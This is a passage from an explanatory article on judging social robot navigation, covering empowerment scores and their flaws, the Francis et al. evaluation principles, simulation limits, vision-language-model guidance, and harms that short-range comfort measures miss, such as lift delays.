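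The comparison between robots is harder to interpret because, as the paper notes, a robot with less success can have a higher empowerment score. The scores for SAC and the straight-line robot differed significantly from all the others, but the robots' success rates also varied. SAC reached its goal in time without a collision in 99 per cent of trials, ORCA in 45.6 per cent, SARL in 44 per cent and the straight-line robot in 5 per cent.

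One reason may be that a collision ends the trial. Suppose a woman has 2 bits of empowerment for five steps, 1 bit for the next five, and 2 bits for the last five. Her average is 1.67 bits. If the robot hits her on the sixth step, her average over the shortened trial is 1.83, so the crash improves the score. Baddam and colleagues think that early endings may have little effect on the average, but a designer should still treat collisions as failures before comparing empowerment.

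The measure also counts crowding that the robot didn't cause, because people get in each other's way. To isolate the robot's effect, a designer could run each trial again without it and take the difference between the results, as in the formula for bystander disempowerment. Averaging over everyone can also hide the effect on one person whom the robot has trapped against a wall.

*Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof, 2020) describes an earlier robot trained to increase people's empowerment directly. The paper reports that the robot reduced people's travel time while still moving efficiently towards its own goal. Participants in an interactive study considered it more social than other methods. Baddam and colleagues ran no trials with people, and say that user studies should check whether their score matches what people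 perceive.

### Judging whether a robot moves considerately

No single score covers everything people expect of a robot. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) sets out eight principles, and the examples here show how a hospital robot could violate each one.

| Principle | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Safety | It bumps into a patient |
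| Comfort | It follows close behind a nurse |
| Legibility | Nobody can tell which way it is about to turn |
| Politeness | It drives between two people who are talking |
| Social competency | It pushes in front of a queue |
| Agent understanding | It expects a patient on crutches to jump aside |
| Proactivity | It waits for someone who is waiting for it |
| Contextual appropriateness | It insists on its usual right of way during an emergency |

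These principles can conflict. A robot that freezes never hits anyone and keeps its distance, but it fails on proactivity and may block the corridor. It would still score perfectly on a test that measured only collisions and distance, so designers should also report whether the robot finished its task and how long other people took to finish theirs.

Common measures of how a robot's movement affects people nearby include the distance the robot keeps, how far people stray from their usual path, how much they slow down, and how comfortable they say they felt. Each can mislead by itself. For example, a person may keep to their usual path because the robot gave them room, or because they didn't notice the robot and it had to brake.

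Simulations make it easy to repeat the same situation hundreds of times, but the results depend on how the simulated people behave. In the tests by Baddam and colleagues, every simulated person used ORCA, so nobody stopped to stare at the robot, walked backwards while talking or refused to give way. Trials with real people include such behaviour, but they are expensive and usually too small to rule out rare accidents. For example, a robot that hit nobody in 488 runs could still average more than one collision a day if it made 200 runs daily.

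A robot can also learn from recordings of people, as in the work on lane changes. This saves the designer from writing a rule for every situation, but the robot learns bad habits along with good ones. Sun and colleagues warn that a model of how people drive may not be what we want a car to optimise. Recordings of people among other people also can't show how people will react to a robot.

Vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, may supply some of the missing rules. In the 2024 system VLM-Social-Nav, Song and colleagues give such a model an image from the robot's camera and ask how the robot should move. A program turns the answer, such as "keep right and slow down", into an extra penalty term for an ordinary planner. The model may recognise a queue or a person signalling the robot to stop, even if nobody has written a rule for it.

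Delay is a problem for this approach. If the model takes two seconds to respond, someone walking at 1.4 metres a second has moved 2.8 metres. The ordinary planner therefore still has to prevent collisions by itself. The model may also misread the scene or apply the social norms of the wrong country. A manoeuvre that looks polite in the image can also hold up people outside it.

### What short-range comfort measures leave out

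Most of these measures cover the few seconds when a robot and a person are close together, but robots can also do harm at a distance. NAVER LABS Europe's *Socially Aware Robot Navigation* describes service robots in a Korean office building that have been using their own lifts. The company is now studying how the robots could share lifts with people, which requires good timing and some negotiation in a small space.

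Suppose a robot takes such a lift 40 times a day, and on a quarter of those trips it fills the last space and someone has to wait three minutes for the next lift. These ten delays add up to 30 minutes a day. If the robot keeps a polite distance from everyone inside, it still gets a perfect comfort score, because the score leaves out the person waiting in the lobby. A wheelchair user who needs as much floor space as the robot may account for most of the delays.

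Comfort scores also leave out people who change their plans to avoid the robot. A man with a walking frame may stop going to the ward kitchen if he finds it tiring to go round a robot that parks nearby. There are then fewer close encounters, so the robot appears to have become more considerate. The empowerment score used by Baddam and colleagues would not capture this either, because it is calculated only one step ahead and only for people who are present.

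A hospital could look for such effects by running the robots on randomly chosen days over several weeks. It would compare the trips that consenting patients and staff make on days with and without robots, including how long they wait for lifts and which places they stop visiting. It should report the results separately for people who walk slowly or use wheelchairs. Some people may stay away on robot-free days because they don't know the robots are off, so the hospital should announce the schedule and ask those who have stopped coming why.
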